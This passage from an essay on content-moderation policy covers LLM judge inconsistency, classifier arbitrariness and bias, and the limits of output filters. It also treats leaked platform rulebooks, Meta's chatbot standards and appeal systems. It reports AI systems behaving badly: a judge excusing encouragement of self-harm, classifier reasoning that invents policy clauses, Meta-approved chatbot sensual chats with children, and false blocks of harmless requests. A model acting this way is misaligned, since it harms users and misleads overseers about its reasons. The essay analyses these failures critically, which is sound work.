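The verdict on a rule can also depend on which other rules accompany it. Liao and colleagues gave six judge models 500 exchanges between a user and an AI, along with a simplified version of OpenAI's Model Spec that contained 57 one-line rules. Each model judged every exchange against the whole list, and separately against each rule alone. It could answer "yes" (a violation), "unsure" or "no", which counted as 1, ½ and 0. Since breaking any rule breaks the list, the answers should satisfy this equation:

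verdict on the whole list = highest verdict on any single rule

The inconsistency rate is the share of exchanges for which the equation fails. Depending on the model, it was roughly 10% to 30% for lists of two randomly chosen rules and 40% to 80% for the full list of 57.

In one exchange, a parent asked for a straight answer about giving melatonin, a sleep aid, to a 10-year-old. The AI gave a dose range, said it would probably try melatonin for a few weeks, and didn't suggest asking a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke the rule "Provide information without giving regulated advice". When it had all 57 rules, it found no violations, including of that rule.

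Part of the rise in inconsistency may come simply from checking more rules. If a model wrongly reports a violation in 2% of single-rule checks, independently each time, it will report at least one violation in 4% of harmless exchanges when there are two rules and in 68% when there are 57. The inconsistency rate would then rise steeply even if the model's verdict on the whole list were always right. The rates may also be lower for everyday traffic, because about two thirds of the exchanges came from collections of odd AI behaviour or of conflicts between principles.

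Another comparison shows more directly that the surrounding rules matter. The researchers gave the models the whole list, had them judge every rule on it, and compared those verdicts with the ones the models gave when they saw each rule alone. The difference was statistically significant for 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the model, and the models nearly always found fewer violations when they had the whole list. Many of the largest differences involved rules of style, such as being warm or creative, where a judge that sees only one rule may be too strict. But the models also became more lenient about some of the rules that OpenAI ranks highest, including one on preventing imminent harm.

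Lawyers also read a rule in the context of the whole text, so some of these changes may be reasonable. In another exchange, a slightly drunk passenger asked whether to take over from a much drunker driver, and the AI told them to take the wheel. gpt-oss-120b judged that this encouraged illegal behaviour when it had only the rule on that subject, but not when it had all 57. The rule about imminent harm partly supports the second verdict. A change by the model Olmo 3 is much harder to defend. It judged that an answer telling an ill user that their death would make their family better off broke the rule against encouraging self-harm when it had only that rule, but excused the answer when it had the whole list.

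Liao and colleagues reply that legal systems have a public order of priority among rules, whereas a judge model weighs rules against each other in an undisclosed way. But publishing an order of priority doesn't reliably solve the problem. When the researchers included OpenAI's ranking of the rules, three models became more consistent, two became less so, and one showed no clear change.

They also tried changing the instructions, the model and the rules. Requiring a verdict on every rule before the overall verdict made three models more consistent and two less so. Training worked better, cutting Gemma 4's inconsistency rate from 71% to 38% by rewarding it when its verdict on the whole list matched its earlier verdicts on single rules. Gemma changed 36% of its whole-list verdicts but fewer than 4% of its single-rule verdicts. The training made it stricter about the whole list, but the researchers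 could equally have trained it to be more lenient about single rules. The lower rate therefore doesn't show that more of its verdicts are right.

The researchers built RuleForge to change the rules, extending the earlier rewriting experiment. One program revises the list to remove ambiguity, while another looks for exchanges that are still ambiguous. The two best revisions made 17.8% and 21.4% of new exchanges consistent and about 4% inconsistent. Both revisions added exemptions and statements about which rules take priority. These are policy decisions, and the researchers say people should check every revised list.

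If the drugs charity adds rules about tone or privacy, its classifier might become more lenient about requests to buy drugs, even though nobody has edited the rule on those requests. Having the classifier check one rule at a time avoids this but gives it more chances to raise a false alarm.

### Equally accurate classifiers that disagree

Chance affects verdicts even when the policy and the training labels stay the same. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, trained a classifier for toxic text 40 times on the same data. They changed only the random seed, which set some of the starting weights and the order of the examples. They kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a leading public model, and calculated:

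arbitrariness = texts on which at least two versions disagree ÷ all texts

The result was 34%. For another type of classifier, with 16 versions, it was 24%.

The 34% includes every text on which even one of the 35 versions disagreed with the rest, so it doesn't mean that a third of verdicts were random. Two versions picked at random disagreed on 8.3% of texts, which is closer to the chance that a user would have received a different verdict if the company had trained the classifier with another seed.

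The researchers also deliberately chose datasets that challenge classifiers, and the public model classified 58% to 83% of texts correctly, depending on the dataset. Versions of a better classifier would probably disagree less on everyday messages. But some conflicts occurred on texts that human annotators had labelled unanimously, so difficulty for people doesn't explain all of them.

Gomez and colleagues compare such a classifier to a judge who flips a coin, but the coin is in effect flipped only once, during training, so the classifier normally gives the same verdict each time a user sends the same message. An outsider therefore can't detect the arbitrariness by testing the deployed classifier alone. They would need to compare several trained versions, which usually only the developer can produce. The developer could also take a majority vote among several versions, but a narrow majority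 would still depend partly on which versions it had trained.

The problem remains when the classifier is given a policy at run time. The five models in the interpretation experiment received identical rules and still disagreed. *xList-Hate* (2026) similarly reports, from earlier studies, that language models used to detect hate speech often disagree markedly about the same content. An operator may choose a model for good reasons, such as price or speed, that have nothing to do with the policy.

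### Dialects, languages and groups

Random disagreement doesn't affect all groups equally. In the first set of classifiers that Gomez and colleagues trained, 35% of anti-LGBTQ texts received conflicting verdicts, compared with about 30% of texts attacking women or men. In the second set, racist texts received conflicting verdicts at more than twice the rate of texts attacking women or men. Some groups would therefore get less predictable protection, even under a policy that lists them all in the same sentence.

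Other errors consistently disadvantage particular speakers. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) tested four language models on hate speech after adding signs of the speaker's ethnicity, stated outright or implied by dialect. Some verdicts changed, at rates that varied by ethnicity. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six open models were more likely to continue passages in that dialect with standard American English than with the dialect itself. Constructions such as "ain't nobody" triggered the strongest bias. The paper didn't test moderation, but a classifier with the same weakness could misread a harmless question about doses that began "Ain't nobody told me how long to wait".

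Training may contribute to these errors. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites research showing that the filters used to clean training data remove a disproportionate amount of African American English. It also cites a finding that reward models are on average about 4% less accurate on text in this dialect. In another study it describes, models described African Americans positively when the text named their race but judged them negatively when only the dialect implied it. An auditor who tests a classifier by inserting the names of groups could therefore miss this bias.

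Classifiers may also apply a policy less accurately in some languages. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 85% on exam questions translated into Spanish, 73% in Swahili and 60% in Yoruba. OpenAI notes that these scores don't directly measure how well the model classifies content under a policy, but a classifier that understands less of a message is probably less likely to notice that an exception applies. On a test of social bias in question answering, both classifiers did better than the general models OpenAI built them from, so specialised training doesn't necessarily make bias worse.

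None of these figures measures how often a content rule is misapplied in a particular dialect or language. The charity could measure this for its own rule by asking speakers of several languages and dialects to write the same questions about doses in their own words, then comparing the verdicts.

### What no filter can guarantee

Better wording, data and training could reduce the errors described so far. But *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that for some policies no improvement can remove every error.

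Their theorem concerns filters that check a model's output. It assumes that the model could produce any finite string of characters, that the filter is a program that always reaches a verdict, and that the policy either forbids or permits each string. Under these assumptions, a filter that blocks exactly the strings the policy forbids exists if and only if an algorithm can decide whether the policy forbids any given string.

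Half of the proof is immediate, because such an algorithm could serve as the filter. For the other half, suppose a perfect filter exists. To find out whether a particular string is forbidden, a program could try prompts and random seeds one after another until the model produces that string, which will eventually happen because the model can produce every string. The filter's verdict then gives the answer, so this procedure is the algorithm.

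Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can correctly answer certain questions in every case, such as whether a computer program will ever stop running. A policy that forbids any program that would ever delete a user's files has the same problem, because a filter can't always work out in advance what a program will do. Any filter for such a policy gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many outputs. If it blocks everything forbidden, it also blocks infinitely many permitted outputs.

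These errors might still be extremely rare in practice, and Amer and colleagues stress that the theorem sets no minimum average error rate. Exact enforcement is possible for a list of banned phrases and, in principle, for outputs of limited length. It may also be possible to enforce a rule while a program runs. A monitor could stop the program when it tries to delete a file, without having to predict this from the code.

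The theorem also doesn't explain a mistake about spacing doses. It assumes that the policy already settles every case, but the main difficulty with the drug rule is deciding what it covers. The theorem does show that a provider can't honestly promise a perfect filter for every policy. Amer and colleagues recommend that a policy state which errors it tolerates, how often, in what uses and against what kind of attacker. They also recommend that it state who reviews the mistakes.

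### Reasons that may not explain the verdict

A classifier's written reasoning may not show an operator why a verdict was wrong. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include invented content, even about the policy itself, so a classifier that blocked a question about doses might cite a clause that the charity never wrote.

In the experiment with 57 rules, there was an example of this from gpt-oss-120b, the general model behind the larger classifier. It judged the advice to the drunk passenger against a single rule, which read only "Do not facilitate or encourage illicit behavior". But in its reasoning it quoted, apparently as policy, a sentence prohibiting "Advice that encourages a person to drive while impaired". That sentence is a plausible application of the rule but doesn't appear in it. Someone who read only the reasoning would think the policy addressed drunk driving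 directly.

The reasoning can also contradict the verdict. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, distinguish under-enforcement, where the reasoning identifies a harm but the verdict is "safe", from over-enforcement, where the reasoning supports allowing the content but the verdict is "unsafe". They combine two scores, one for whether the reasoning applies the policy correctly and one for whether the verdict follows from the reasoning:

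consistency = λ × policy score + (1 − λ) × verdict score

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of each score. Classifiers tended to be less accurate on content where their consistency scores were low.

To improve both, the researchers had a "teacher" model write reasons for labelled examples and trained a classifier on those with high consistency scores. They also trained it to keep the parts of the network involved in reasoning linked to those involved in the verdict. With a small Qwen model, the average F1 for harmful prompts rose from 69.9% to 81.6%, and the consistency score rose from 8.02 to 9.39.

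A higher consistency score doesn't prove that the reasons explain the verdicts. The teacher model received the correct label before it wrote anything, so the classifier learned from justifications for verdicts already decided. A more consistent classifier can also be less accurate. In a separate comparison, a different training method scored higher than ConsisGuard on consistency (9.65 against 9.36) but slightly lower on F1 (80.7% against 81.6%).

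Some evidence suggests that classifiers reach a verdict before they write their reasons. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) used a linear probe on a classifier's activations to estimate its confidence that content was harmful. The estimate was about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the verdict. When the classifier reasoned again from scratch several times, its verdict changed for only 5.08% of inputs. In a similar test, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 2.5% of verdicts on text changed, and that longer reasoning was no more likely to be correct.

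The repeated attempts are weak evidence, since a person who does the same sum five times should also get the same answer each time, even though the working matters. The probe is more persuasive, but a verdict that is predictable early could still depend on some later steps. Both papers also present faster classifiers that skip the reasoning. Reasoning clearly affected the verdicts of the classifier AdaGuard, correcting some and making others wrong. It may matter more for unusual policies than for familiar kinds of harm.

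Even if written reasons don't reveal the cause of a verdict, they can show whether the classifier has given a valid justification for it. A reviewer who sees that the reasoning misquotes the policy, or supports the opposite verdict, has good grounds to reconsider the decision. The operator can test whether the cited clause caused a block by deleting the clause and running the classifier again, as Li and colleagues did in their deletion test. If the classifier still blocks the content and no other rule covers it, the stated reason did not decide the verdict.

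## What social media showed about public rules and hidden guidelines

Social media companies have spent about twenty years writing content rules and getting moderators to apply them. The largest platforms ended up with short public standards that users could read and much longer internal enforcement guidelines that moderators followed. As a result, even a user who knew the public standards well might not know whether a post was allowed.

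### How one page of rules became two texts

Facebook had internal rules before public ones. When Dave Willner joined its new moderation team in November 2009, the company still had no public standards. Moderators worked from about a page of things to delete, such as Hitler and naked people, with no explanation of why. Charlotte Willner, already a moderator there, recalled that most of her early training amounted to "Feel bad? Take it down." YouTube's moderators also started with a single page, in 2006.

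One page of rules was enough while Facebook's moderators had similar backgrounds. They were mostly recent graduates living near San Francisco, but in 2010 the company began using contractors in Hyderabad, India. One list for trainees there described the visible features of a forbidden sexual image, then told them to remove anything else that felt sexual. Within a day or two, the team was wrongly removing pictures of open-mouthed kissing.

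Facebook responded by replacing judgments with things a moderator could see. Dave Willner, who wrote a first draft of the rules that ran to about 15,000 words, explained that a company can tell moderators to delete photos with orange hats in them, but not photos with ugly clothes. Moderators for a time removed a threat if it specified at least three of four details: a time, a place, a method and a target. They would have left up a threat to stab a named person, which specifies only a method and a target, but removed it if it also said "tomorrow".

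Precise rules need exceptions, and adding them made the rulebooks longer. In 2007 YouTube removed a video of four men beating a prisoner, under its rule on gratuitous violence. Journalists and protesters explained that an Egyptian activist had posted it to expose police abuse. YouTube then restored the video and wrote another exception. By 2018 Facebook's internal rulebook had more than 80 pages. The public standards drew on it but left out most of the detail, and they changed much less often.

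### What the disclosures added to the public rules

In May 2017 the Guardian reported on more than 100 of Facebook's training manuals, spreadsheets and flowcharts, in a story The Irish Times also ran as *Facebook’s secret rulebook on sex, terrorism and violence*. The manuals showed choices that the public standards had left vague. For example, *Facebook’s Content Screening Guidelines Leaked* (Morris, 2017) describes how moderators generally left up videos of violent deaths but marked them as disturbing, because Facebook thought such images could raise public awareness.

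The media law blog Inforrm (2017) noted that Facebook moderators were supposed to remove "someone shoot Trump" but could leave up instructions for breaking a woman's neck. Facebook tolerated threats that weren't too specific, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook pulls back the curtain on what kinds of speech it tolerates* (2018). That would explain why the instructions could stay up, but not why the Trump threat had to be removed, since it gives no time or place. Presumably a stricter rule protected presidents. Critics could now quote these examples and ask why women in general got less protection.

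Facebook itself published enforcement guidelines in April 2018. *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process* (Bickert, 2018) announced the release and a new right to appeal decisions on individual posts. *Facebook Tries to Bring More Transparency to Opaque Set of Guidelines* (Lev-Ram, 2018) pointed out that the rules weren't new, but the company now explained them in more depth. The public text was 27 pages long, so it probably omitted much of the internal rulebook, although page counts are a rough way to compare documents.

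TikTok's hidden rules restricted videos in a way users couldn't see. In March 2020, The Intercept's *TikTok Told Moderators to Suppress Posts by “Ugly” People and the Poor* reproduced instructions to keep certain videos out of the "For You" feed, the source of most large audiences on the app. Moderators could exclude a video because the speaker had a beer belly or too many wrinkles, or because the wall behind them was cracked. Excluded videos stayed online, so their makers might have assumed that people didn't like them.

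TikTok said these rules were an early, blunt attempt to prevent bullying and were no longer in use. But the document justified them as a way to keep new users and didn't mention bullying. Readers could check the company's explanation against the text, which they couldn't have done if a recommendation algorithm had learned to favour attractive people in expensive homes. A second document, on livestreams, set a permanent ban for harming "national honor" and a one-month suspension for degrading people because of their race or disability. TikTok said most of the livestream rules were out of use or had never applied, but The Intercept's sources said moderators used both documents until at least late 2019.

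Facebook's public guidelines still had large gaps three years after the 2018 release. In October 2021, The Intercept's *Revealed* reproduced the company's list of dangerous individuals and organisations, which had more than 4,000 entries, along with the internal policy for applying it. Facebook forbade users to praise anyone in the top tier, but its public text gave only a few examples of praise, while moderators had definitions and a long series of borderline cases. Users also couldn't look up who was on the list. Nearly 1,000 entries came from a US government sanctions list, and the top tier included an Iranian tractor manufacturer.

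Facebook argued that publishing the list would endanger its staff and help banned groups evade the rules. Evasion is a plausible concern, since a group that learns it is listed can change its name. But the company gave The Intercept no details of any specific threat to its staff, and secrecy meant that ordinary users could break the rule without knowing it.

The leak let people object to particular entries. Global Voices' *Facebook’s ‘Dangerous Individuals and Organizations’ list concerns Oromo users in Ethiopia* (2021) reports objections to the listing of the Oromo Liberation Army as a "violent non-state actor". Some users said they couldn't mention the group's name. The leaked rules let people praise groups in that category for non-violent actions, so naming one should have been allowed. If those users were right, Facebook was enforcing the listing more strictly than its own rules required,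 which is a separate complaint from the objection that the group shouldn't have been listed.

Publishing a list won't prevent mistakes in applying it. In May 2021 Facebook deleted Palestinians' posts about events at the Al-Aqsa Mosque because its staff confused the mosque with a listed organisation that had "Al-Aqsa" in its name.

In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, loosened its hate speech rules. Schneider (2025), in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, compared the old and new public texts and found several new permissions, including one for calling people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation. The Intercept's *Leaked Meta Rules* (2025) then published internal training examples marked "Allow" or "Remove". "Mexican immigrants are trash!" was marked "Allow", while a post comparing Hispanic people to dirty ground was marked "Remove". Meta's public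 standards still prohibited direct attacks based on ethnicity or national origin, so a careful reader would probably have expected Meta to remove both posts.

After the article appeared, Meta said its materials had mistakenly marked one example, an abusive comment about a 17-year-old's gender identity, as allowed. Without the leak, moderators might have kept learning the opposite of the intended rule. A wrong label in a classifier's training data can also teach the classifier the wrong rule, and outsiders seldom see those labels.

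### Cross-check and the users with different rules

A public rule can also mislead people about whom it applies to. Mark Zuckerberg had said that Facebook's standards applied to everyone, whatever their status or fame. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had exempted prominent users from some or all of its rules (excerpted in the Social Science Research Council's *Facebook Says Its Rules Apply to All*). An internal review had called this a "breach of trust", according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly has a 'secret elite' of users*.

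Facebook's cross-check system covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. Facebook had told the Oversight Board, an outside group that reviews its moderation, that the system applied to only a "small number of decisions", as Fortune (2021) reports.

The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* describes how the system worked in 2022. Meta usually removed an ordinary user's post if a moderator or software found that it broke a rule. A flagged post from a user on the cross-check list stayed up while it went to a regional team and then to a more specialised team, which could pass it on to senior staff. The process ended as soon as any reviewer decided that the post was allowed. If each extra reviewer wrongly cleared one violating post in ten, two extra reviews would leave 19% of violating posts up for good, and four would leave 34%.

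The reviews took more than five days on average, and about 12 days for posts from the United States. One post waited 222 days. Meta acknowledged that posts get most of their views when they are new, so even a correct decision often came too late. In one case, a Brazilian football star posted intimate images of another person without consent, and people viewed the video 56 million times before Meta removed it.

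Listed users also had better access to the exceptions. Meta's rules let some posts stay up because they were newsworthy, for example, but only specialised teams could apply that exception. Cross-check guaranteed that a listed user's post would reach one of those teams before any removal. An ordinary user could cite the same exception but had little chance of reaching anyone with the authority to apply it. An AI filter could have the same fault if a fast classifier blocked the question about spacing doses outright and only a slower one could apply the harm-reduction exception.

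Meta was making about 100 million attempts to enforce its rules each day, so even 99% accuracy would have meant a million mistakes a day. When it extended second reviews to some ordinary users' posts, reviewers reversed 70% to 80% of the initial decisions. That rate doesn't apply to all removals, because software chose these posts partly for how likely the initial decisions were to be wrong. But if nobody reviewed a post within a few days, Meta enforced the original decision, so it was probably removing many harmless posts that its own software had picked out as doubtful cases.

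Readers could not have learned any of this from the public standards. Meta also had automatic exemptions, which it called "technical corrections", that protected particular users from enforcement of particular rules about a thousand times a day. An AI provider could exempt favoured customers in the same way without changing its written policy. Even the Oversight Board, which was asking at Meta's invitation, got full answers to only 58 of its 74 questions.

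### Meta's rules for what its chatbots could write

The disclosure most relevant to AI came in August 2025, when Reuters reported on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The story, which Global News published as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, describes more than 200 pages of rules for Meta's chatbots' answers. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

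The document allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. One example approved a romantic compliment to a user who gave their age as eight, although another rule forbade describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. The standards prohibited hate speech but made an exception for statements demeaning people for characteristics such as race, and allowed chatbots to argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. A chatbot could also write a false article saying that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection, as long as it added that the claim was untrue.

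Other rules were more cautious. Chatbots couldn't encourage users to break the law, and they couldn't give definitive medical advice in words such as "I recommend". A chatbot answering the question about doses might therefore have been allowed to mention the usual interval as a fact but not to recommend it. The standards suggested answering one request for a topless picture of the singer Taylor Swift with an image of her holding an enormous fish. A user who received that image would know it wasn't what they had asked for, but might not realise that a content rule was the reason.

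Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages allowing romantic role-play with children, which it called errors that contradicted its policies. A spokesman acknowledged that Meta had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. The company hadn't revised the other passages Reuters had questioned, and it declined to share the updated document.

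On 15 August, Senator Hawley (2025) quoted the text in a letter to Zuckerberg and demanded that Meta preserve its records and hand them over. Senator Markey found it "inexplicable" that the passage had ever been in the standards, even if Meta now called it an error. Meta later changed its chatbots to block conversations with teenagers about self-harm and romance, according to an update to The Decoder's *Meta's leaked chatbot rules align with the company's push* (2025).

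Pressure over children's safety has continued since then. By October 2026, Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement on the issue, and eight states had sued OpenAI over harm to children and other complaints (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). It is unclear how much the leaked standards contributed to either.

### What critics could do with a text

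The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers, but someone who knew only about those conversations could reasonably have thought the models were malfunctioning. The standards showed that Meta's staff had approved at least some behaviour of this kind, which is a more serious charge. Testing a model can't establish what its developer intended. If the chatbot's weights had leaked instead, outsiders could have run the model and recorded its answers, but they couldn't have quoted a written rule or asked Meta why its staff had approved it.

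Jeff Horwitz, the reporter who obtained the document, said in *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025) that staff and contractors consulted it to decide which answers were acceptable, and that Meta used it to train the model. The rules weren't the policy of a separate filter, so the case is good evidence for writing rules down, but not for enforcing them with a guard classifier. Deleting a passage from the document also didn't by itself change how any chatbot behaved.

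Leaks are an unreliable form of inspection. A leak shows the rules at one moment, and the company can reply that it has since changed them, as TikTok did. Leaks also require someone with access who is willing to share the document. A moderator working for an outsourcing firm leaked one version of Facebook's rules in 2012, and many thousands of people have had to read such manuals to do their jobs. A policy-as-input classifier can apply a policy that only a handful of employees have read. Replacing moderators with software could therefore make hidden guidelines less likely to leak, even though they are still written in plain language.

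After the Reuters story, the software developer Willison (2025), in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, described documents like Meta's as some of the best available guides to how AI systems should behave. He wished companies were more open about them, though he understood why this one was confidential. A company that expects critics to read its borderline examples may publish better ones, but it may also be tempted to write fewer down.

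### Posts have audiences and blocked answers don't

People who post on social media know what their posts contained, and any audience may notice when a post disappears. Users can also compare a removed post with similar ones that stayed up, as anyone who had lost a post for nudity could do with the football star's video. Chatbot conversations are private, so someone who is refused an answer about drug doses can't see whether the same service answered someone else. They may also be reluctant to complain in public, since that would mean admitting to illegal drug use.

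When an output classifier stops an answer, the user doesn't see what it blocked, so they can't argue that it was harmless, as the author of a deleted post can. They may not know whether there was a complete answer. If the classifier makes the same mistake in 10,000 conversations, each user sees one failed request. TikTok's hidden demotion of videos is a closer comparison than the deletion of a post, because the people affected had little reason to suspect that a rule existed.

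Chatbot companies also have a different role from social media platforms. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek told Reuters that hosting a user's troubling post isn't the same as producing such material. Horwitz similarly told Hendrix that a company can't call itself just a platform when its own chatbot wrote the words. This gives AI companies a stronger reason to restrict what their systems produce. Meta's standards reflected this difference by barring its chatbot from making some sexualised images of celebrities that Horwitz believed users could post themselves. Users whose questions go unanswered mainly lose information, rather than the chance to speak that they lose when a post is removed. Arguments about free expression on social media may therefore need changing before they apply to chatbots.

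Mistakes also spread harm differently. A dangerous post can reach millions of people before anyone removes it, while a dangerous answer from an AI usually reaches one person, who may be about to act on it. If a filter wrongly blocks the question about doses, no follower or journalist sees what happens to the person who asked.

Chatbots are easier to test than Facebook in one respect, because a researcher can repeat or reword a question without publishing anything harmful. On Facebook, the researcher would have to post material that might break the rules and wait for someone to report it. But chatbot tests reveal only how the service treats the researcher's own account. If a provider treated chosen customers differently, as Facebook did with cross-check, the researcher could run thousands of tests without finding out.

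## Contesting a decision: notices, appeals and outside review

To contest a decision, a user needs to know which rule the service applied, why the service thinks the rule covers their case, and whether a person or software decided. They also need to find somebody who can reverse the decision. Someone who asks about spacing doses and gets the reply "Something went wrong" won't look for an appeal form. An appeal also won't help if the staff who read it have no power over the filter.

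European law now gives social media users most of these things, so platforms offer the best evidence of how well they work.

### What platforms in Europe owe their users

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) came fully into force in February 2024. Four of its articles deal with explaining and contesting decisions about content:

| Article | Applies to | Main requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | All intermediary services, including search engines | Terms that explain in plain language what the service restricts and how it enforces this, including the use of algorithms and human review |
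| 17 | Hosting services, which store what users provide | A statement of reasons for each restriction: the facts, the rule, why the content broke it, whether software was involved, and how to seek redress |
| 20 | Online platforms, which also spread users' content to the public | A free complaints system, open for at least six months after the decision, in which software alone can't decide the outcome |
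| 21 | Online platforms | Cooperation with an independent dispute body that the user chooses |

Small companies are exempt from Articles 20 and 21.

Suppose Facebook removed a post explaining how long to wait between doses. It would have to tell the user which rule the post broke and why, and the user could file a complaint arguing that the advice is meant to prevent overdoses. Qualified staff would have to supervise the decision on that complaint. If the complaint failed, the user could go to an outside body. Hughes, who runs one of these bodies, explains in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (2026) that they must be impartial and charge users little or nothing. They can't force a platform to accept their decisions.

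According to European Commission figures reported in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026), users contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms reversed about 30% of them, nearly 50 million. People are more likely to contest decisions they think are wrong, so the 30% isn't an error rate for moderation as a whole. Without the complaints, most of the reversed decisions would probably have stood.

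The outside bodies handle far fewer cases. The Commission counted just over 1,800 involving major platforms, and the bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of them. Appeals Centre Europe, the Dublin body that Hughes runs, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026 and issued over 10,000 decisions, according to RTÉ. These numbers are much higher than the Commission's, so the two sets of figures must cover different periods or count different things. Where it could review the content, Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

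The 59% figure doesn't show how often platforms wrongly remove posts, because it includes cases brought by people who wanted a post removed. Euronews (2026) reports that in 1,400 cases a platform had left up content reported as hate speech, and that the centre overturned 70% of those decisions.

In many of its decisions, the centre also did not assess whether the platform had applied its rule correctly. According to its first report, published in October 2025, the centre ruled for users in more than three quarters of about 1,500 decisions. But RTÉ noted that around two thirds of those rulings were "default decisions", made without a review of the content. The centre reviewed the content and disagreed with the platform in only about a quarter of all the decisions. YouTube sent the centre no content, so the centre decided only 29 of 343 eligible disputes involving YouTube, according to an AFP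 story in Dawn.

In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues review 2025 data from several of these bodies and also identify platforms' participation and information-sharing as limits on the system. Some of them work for a dispute body and have an interest in stronger cooperation, but it is hard to see how anyone could review a decision properly without seeing the content.

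### Two automated removals that reached the Oversight Board

Meta set up the Oversight Board, which takes a small number of cases from users who have already appealed to the company. Meta has agreed to follow the Board's decisions on individual posts. The company must respond to the Board's wider recommendations but can reject them.

One of the Oversight Board's first cases involved an exception much like the one in the drug rule. In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted a pink image on Instagram to raise awareness of breast cancer. According to the Board, the image contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of them with visible nipples. Meta's software removed the post for nudity, although the policy explicitly allowed nudity for breast cancer awareness. Meta restored the post after the Board selected the case, and in January 2021 the Board overturned the original decision.

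For future posts of this kind, the Oversight Board recommended that Meta tell users when software had enforced a rule and let them appeal to a person in certain cases. It also recommended that Meta get better at detecting text within images, since the words on the Brazilian post were the best evidence that the exception applied. Finally, the Board wanted Meta to audit a representative sample of automated removals, which would find mistakes that nobody had appealed.

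Meta committed to act on three of the recommendations, including the one on detection, and was still assessing three others. These commitments did not eliminate the problem. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Breast Self Exam* (2024) describes a later case about the same kind of content, in which the Board's earlier recommendations on detection and auditing were relevant again.

The second case shows how a successful appeal can leave the cause of a mistake in place. A Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon, based on the national police crest, that appeared to show three officers beating someone with batons. A reviewer had wrongly added the cartoon to a Media Matching Service bank, a store of images that Meta's software compares with users' posts. The software then removed matching posts automatically.

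According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), 215 people appealed against removals of the cartoon, and Meta's reviewers sided with 98% of them. Until the case reached the Board, Meta's software still kept removing the cartoon because the company had left it in the bank of images to be removed automatically.

The Board overturned the removal and asked Meta to set a time limit for taking wrongly banked images out of the bank. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* reports that some teams were building ways to flag such images for another review. Meta was also testing a "hygiene sweep" that would use patterns in appeals to find the sources of repeated mistakes.

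An AI provider could have the same problem with a guard classifier. If a reviewer agrees that the question about doses was harmless but nobody corrects the policy, training data or threshold, the classifier will probably block the question the next time someone asks it. Correcting the classifier is also harder than deleting an image from a bank, because the mistake may be spread across its weights.

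### What users of AI services see

When a classifier blocks a request in the Claude apps, the app often runs it again on a less capable model, shows a notice about the switch, and labels the answer with that model's name, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The app does not retry some requests, including those that try to extract the model's internal reasoning.

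Users learn from the notice that a filter acted, but they may struggle to work out why. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so the words that caused the block may not be in the user's own message.

The refusal marker sent to developers usually includes a policy area, but Anthropic's documented fields don't include the clause the request supposedly broke or the policy version. Anthropic also charges for some requests blocked before any output, in categories where it measures few false positives. Biology is one of these categories, so a biologist can be charged for a request that was blocked by mistake.

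*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes one such notice, which Helton received in April 2026 while using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Helton had asked about new configuration options for git hooks, small programs that run automatically when a developer changes code. According to the notice, the request appeared to violate the Usage Policy and had triggered restrictions on cyber content. The notice linked to the policy and to a form for requesting an adjustment. Helton could therefore tell what kind of rule was involved and where to go next, but not which part of the policy the question appeared to violate.

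OpenAI distinguishes "system-level safety messages", which block, slow or reroute a request, from "model-level refusals", in which the model responds but declines to help. A system-level block in the API can return the error code `cyber_policy`, which again identifies the subject but not the policy clause.

A model's own refusal is normally ordinary text, with no error code or separate notice. It may include a reason, though not necessarily the real one. The user may find the refusal easier to understand than an error code, but it doesn't prove that any written rule was involved.

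### Appeals against bans and reports about blocks

The formal appeals at Anthropic and OpenAI mostly concern access to an account or a model, not single answers:

| Decision | What the user can do |
| --- | --- |
| Claude's classifier blocks a request | Edit it, try another model or use "Send feedback" |
| Anthropic issues a warning | Email the company |
| Anthropic bans an account | Fill out an appeal form |
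| OpenAI blocks a clearly defensive cybersecurity request | Contact Support with the error and request details |
| OpenAI temporarily limits access to a cyber model | Ask Support to restore it early |
| OpenAI rejects an application for verified cyber access | Try again if the system allows it; Support can't override the decision |

Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* covers the second and third rows. Feedback about a blocked request is different from an appeal. Anthropic says on its Opus 5 help page that reports of wrong blocks help it narrow its safeguards, but it doesn't promise the user a decision.

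OpenAI's temporary limits can also affect people who did nothing suspicious. *Cybersecurity checks* says OpenAI may suspend access for a whole organisation if it doesn't give each of its users a separate identifier. Anyone who wants access back before the seven days end has to contact Support.

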